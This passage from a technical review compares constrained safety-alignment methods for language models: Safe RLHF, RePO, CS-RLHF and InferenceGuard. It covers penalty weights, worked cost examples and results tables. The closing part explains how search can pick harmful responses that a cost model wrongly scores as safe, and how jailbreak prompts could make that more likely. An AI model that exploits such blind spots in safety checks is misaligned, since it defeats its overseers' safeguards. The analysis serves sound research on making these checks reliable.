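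By contrast, a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness that hardly changed when the weight rose from 0 to 0.6 or to 2.0. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. A judge that does not clearly separate the two qualities could miss a trade-off between them. Another possible explanation is that raising the weight improves the scores of cost models more than it improves safety. Only human ratings could settle which explanation is right.

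The calibration also depends on the prompts. Suppose one prompt in ten resembles the two-response example, the others carry no risk, and the budget is 0.02. The correct weight is 2.4, which gives the harmful response a probability of 0.2 on the risky prompts. If half the prompts in use are risky, the average cost is 0.1, five times the budget. Chittepu and colleagues suggest resampling the calibration prompts and using one of the higher weights that result, but they do not analyse how well this works. Resampling a set with few risky prompts would not reveal a change this large.

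### When safe prompts pay for unsafe ones

Another weakness of a limit on average harm is that, when costs can be negative, very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. In Safe RLHF, a cost of zero separates safe responses from unsafe ones, and a very safe response has a cost well below zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example with two prompts, where one response has a cost of −10 and the other 5. Their average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation". It is another case of credit for unused budget, with the credit moving from one user's prompt to another's.

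Their method, RePO, removes the credit by rectifying the cost of every response before averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,c\}\big]$$

In the example, the average rectified cost is 2.5. It can be zero only if every response is safe, so one weight shared across prompts can enforce the constraint on each of them, without per-prompt multipliers. The weight rises, up to a cap, whenever a batch contains an unsafe response, and it never falls. With a finite weight and $\beta>0$, however, the average under the optimal policy can approach zero but not reach it, as in the two-response example.

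The practical algorithm simplifies this objective. It uses only the reward for safe responses, but for unsafe ones it also uses the difference between their cost and the average cost of all responses, including safe ones. Suppose three equally likely responses have the same reward and costs of −1, 1 and 9. The average cost is 3, so the update makes the response with a cost of 1 more likely. The safe response, with a cost of −1, gets no such boost because the algorithm ignores its cost. This inference from the published update suggests that training could favour mildly unsafe responses over safe ones for a time.

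Even so, RePO's results were good. Peng and colleagues started from two language models and compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which aligns a model with each objective in turn. They estimated cost with a learned model and also asked GPT-4 to judge safety.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
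| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF rows show the compensation. With Llama, Safe RLHF's average cost was well below zero, yet the same cost model rated 23% of its responses unsafe. RePO had a much lower average cost in that test, so some of its advantage may come from being stricter overall. The Alpaca comparison is more informative because the two methods had similar average costs and RePO still cut the unsafe share from 9.4% to 3.9%.

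The cost model used to train RePO also produced the 96.1% and 91.5% figures. GPT-4's lower figures come largely from different prompts, so the gap does not directly measure the cost model's error. But GPT-4 classified more than a quarter of RePO's responses as unsafe, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that nearly every response is safe.

### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the constraint on the average but fix the weight in advance. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

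$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\max\{0,\ \mathbb{E}[c]-d\}$$

with a KL term during training. They prove that $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the violation below $\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest size of the reward.

The proof needs a factor of 2 if rewards can be negative. Suppose a safe response has a reward of −1 and no cost, an unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the budget is zero. For $\epsilon=0.6$, the theorem allows a weight of 1.67. At that weight, the unsafe response scores −0.67 and the safe one −1, so the policy always chooses the unsafe response and the violation is 1.

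The theorem's weight also grows without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks, which is unnecessary when strong duality holds, because exact penalty theory then guarantees no violation at any weight above $\lambda^*$. In the two-response example with a budget of 0.1, any fixed weight above 3.2 gives the harmful response a probability of exactly 0.1. The designer needs only an upper bound on $\lambda^*$, which is the main advantage over LARA's signed penalty. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight in practice and report that it keeps safety high.

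The three methods differ in where they rectify the cost. The last column applies each formula to costs of −10 and 5, with a limit of zero.

| Method | How it sets the weight | What the weight multiplies | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARA | Search on sample prompts | Average signed cost | −2.5 |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed in advance | Excess of the average over the limit | 0 |
| RePO | Rises in training, up to a cap | Average excess of each response | 2.5 |

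The cost model in CS-RLHF outputs a number between 0 and 1, so costs are never negative. Compensation can still occur within the budget, and Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety only on average.

Work on language models puts as much effort into the cost model as into the penalty. Safe RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons of which response is more harmful and on labels of whether each one is safe. Five responses give ten comparisons but only five labels, and Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can push a safe response's cost above zero, which marks it as unsafe, merely because another response was safer. This can happen only if the model is not flexible enough, training is incomplete or the judgements conflict, all of which are common. Otherwise, the model can fit both the labels and the comparisons by keeping the cost of every safe response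 below zero and ranking the responses correctly.

Their examples show that such errors do occur. The Safe RLHF cost model gave a score of 0.70, which counts as unsafe, to a reply that refused to help obtain government data and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues instead train a classifier on safe and unsafe labels alone. It gave this reply 0.35, which counts as safe, and agreed with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. People preferred CS-RLHF's responses in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Because the method changed both the penalty and the cost model, this preference does not show how much the fixed weight contributed.

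### Almost surely safe, according to a model

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, make the strongest claim. Their method, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged and adds the remaining safety budget to the state, as in the control methods that track cost so far. The budget $z$ starts at $d$, and after each token (a word or part of a word) with cost $c_t$ it becomes

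$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma}$$

Once the budget runs out, the task cost becomes infinite. Any policy with a finite expected task cost must therefore stay within budget with probability one, or "almost surely", because even a tiny chance of an infinite cost would make the expected cost infinite. If such a policy exists, the optimal policy is also almost surely safe.

The theorem requires non-negative costs and an optimal policy. The Safe RLHF cost model can give negative scores, as the averages in the RePO experiments show. Unless the designer clips these scores to zero, a harmless opening can offset the cost of harmful text later in the response. The algorithm used in practice is also not optimal. It samples several continuations at a time, keeps the most promising and replaces the infinite cost with a large number. If the cost model can score only finished responses, a small network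 predicts whether each continuation will stay within budget.

In tests with a budget of 10, 91.04% of responses stayed within budget when the underlying model was Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% did when it was Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been safety-trained. Alpaca-7B's 9% failure rate arises because the theorem describes the optimal policy, while the tests searched a limited number of samples. Lagrangian versions of the competing methods had reasonable average costs, but individual responses exceeded the budget, and the methods were too cautious when responses were already safe.

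The cost model from Safe RLHF both supplied the method's costs and measured the results, so all these figures are relative to it. If it gives a harmful response zero cost, that response counts as safe with probability one. Searching more candidates makes such a response easier to find. If 2% of candidates are harmful with an estimated cost of zero, a set of eight contains at least one of them 15% of the time, and a set of 100 does 87% of the time. If those candidates also have the highest rewards, the search will choose them. Prompts written to get round a model's safeguards could make such responses more common, and Ji and colleagues leave open whether their guarantee holds against those prompts.
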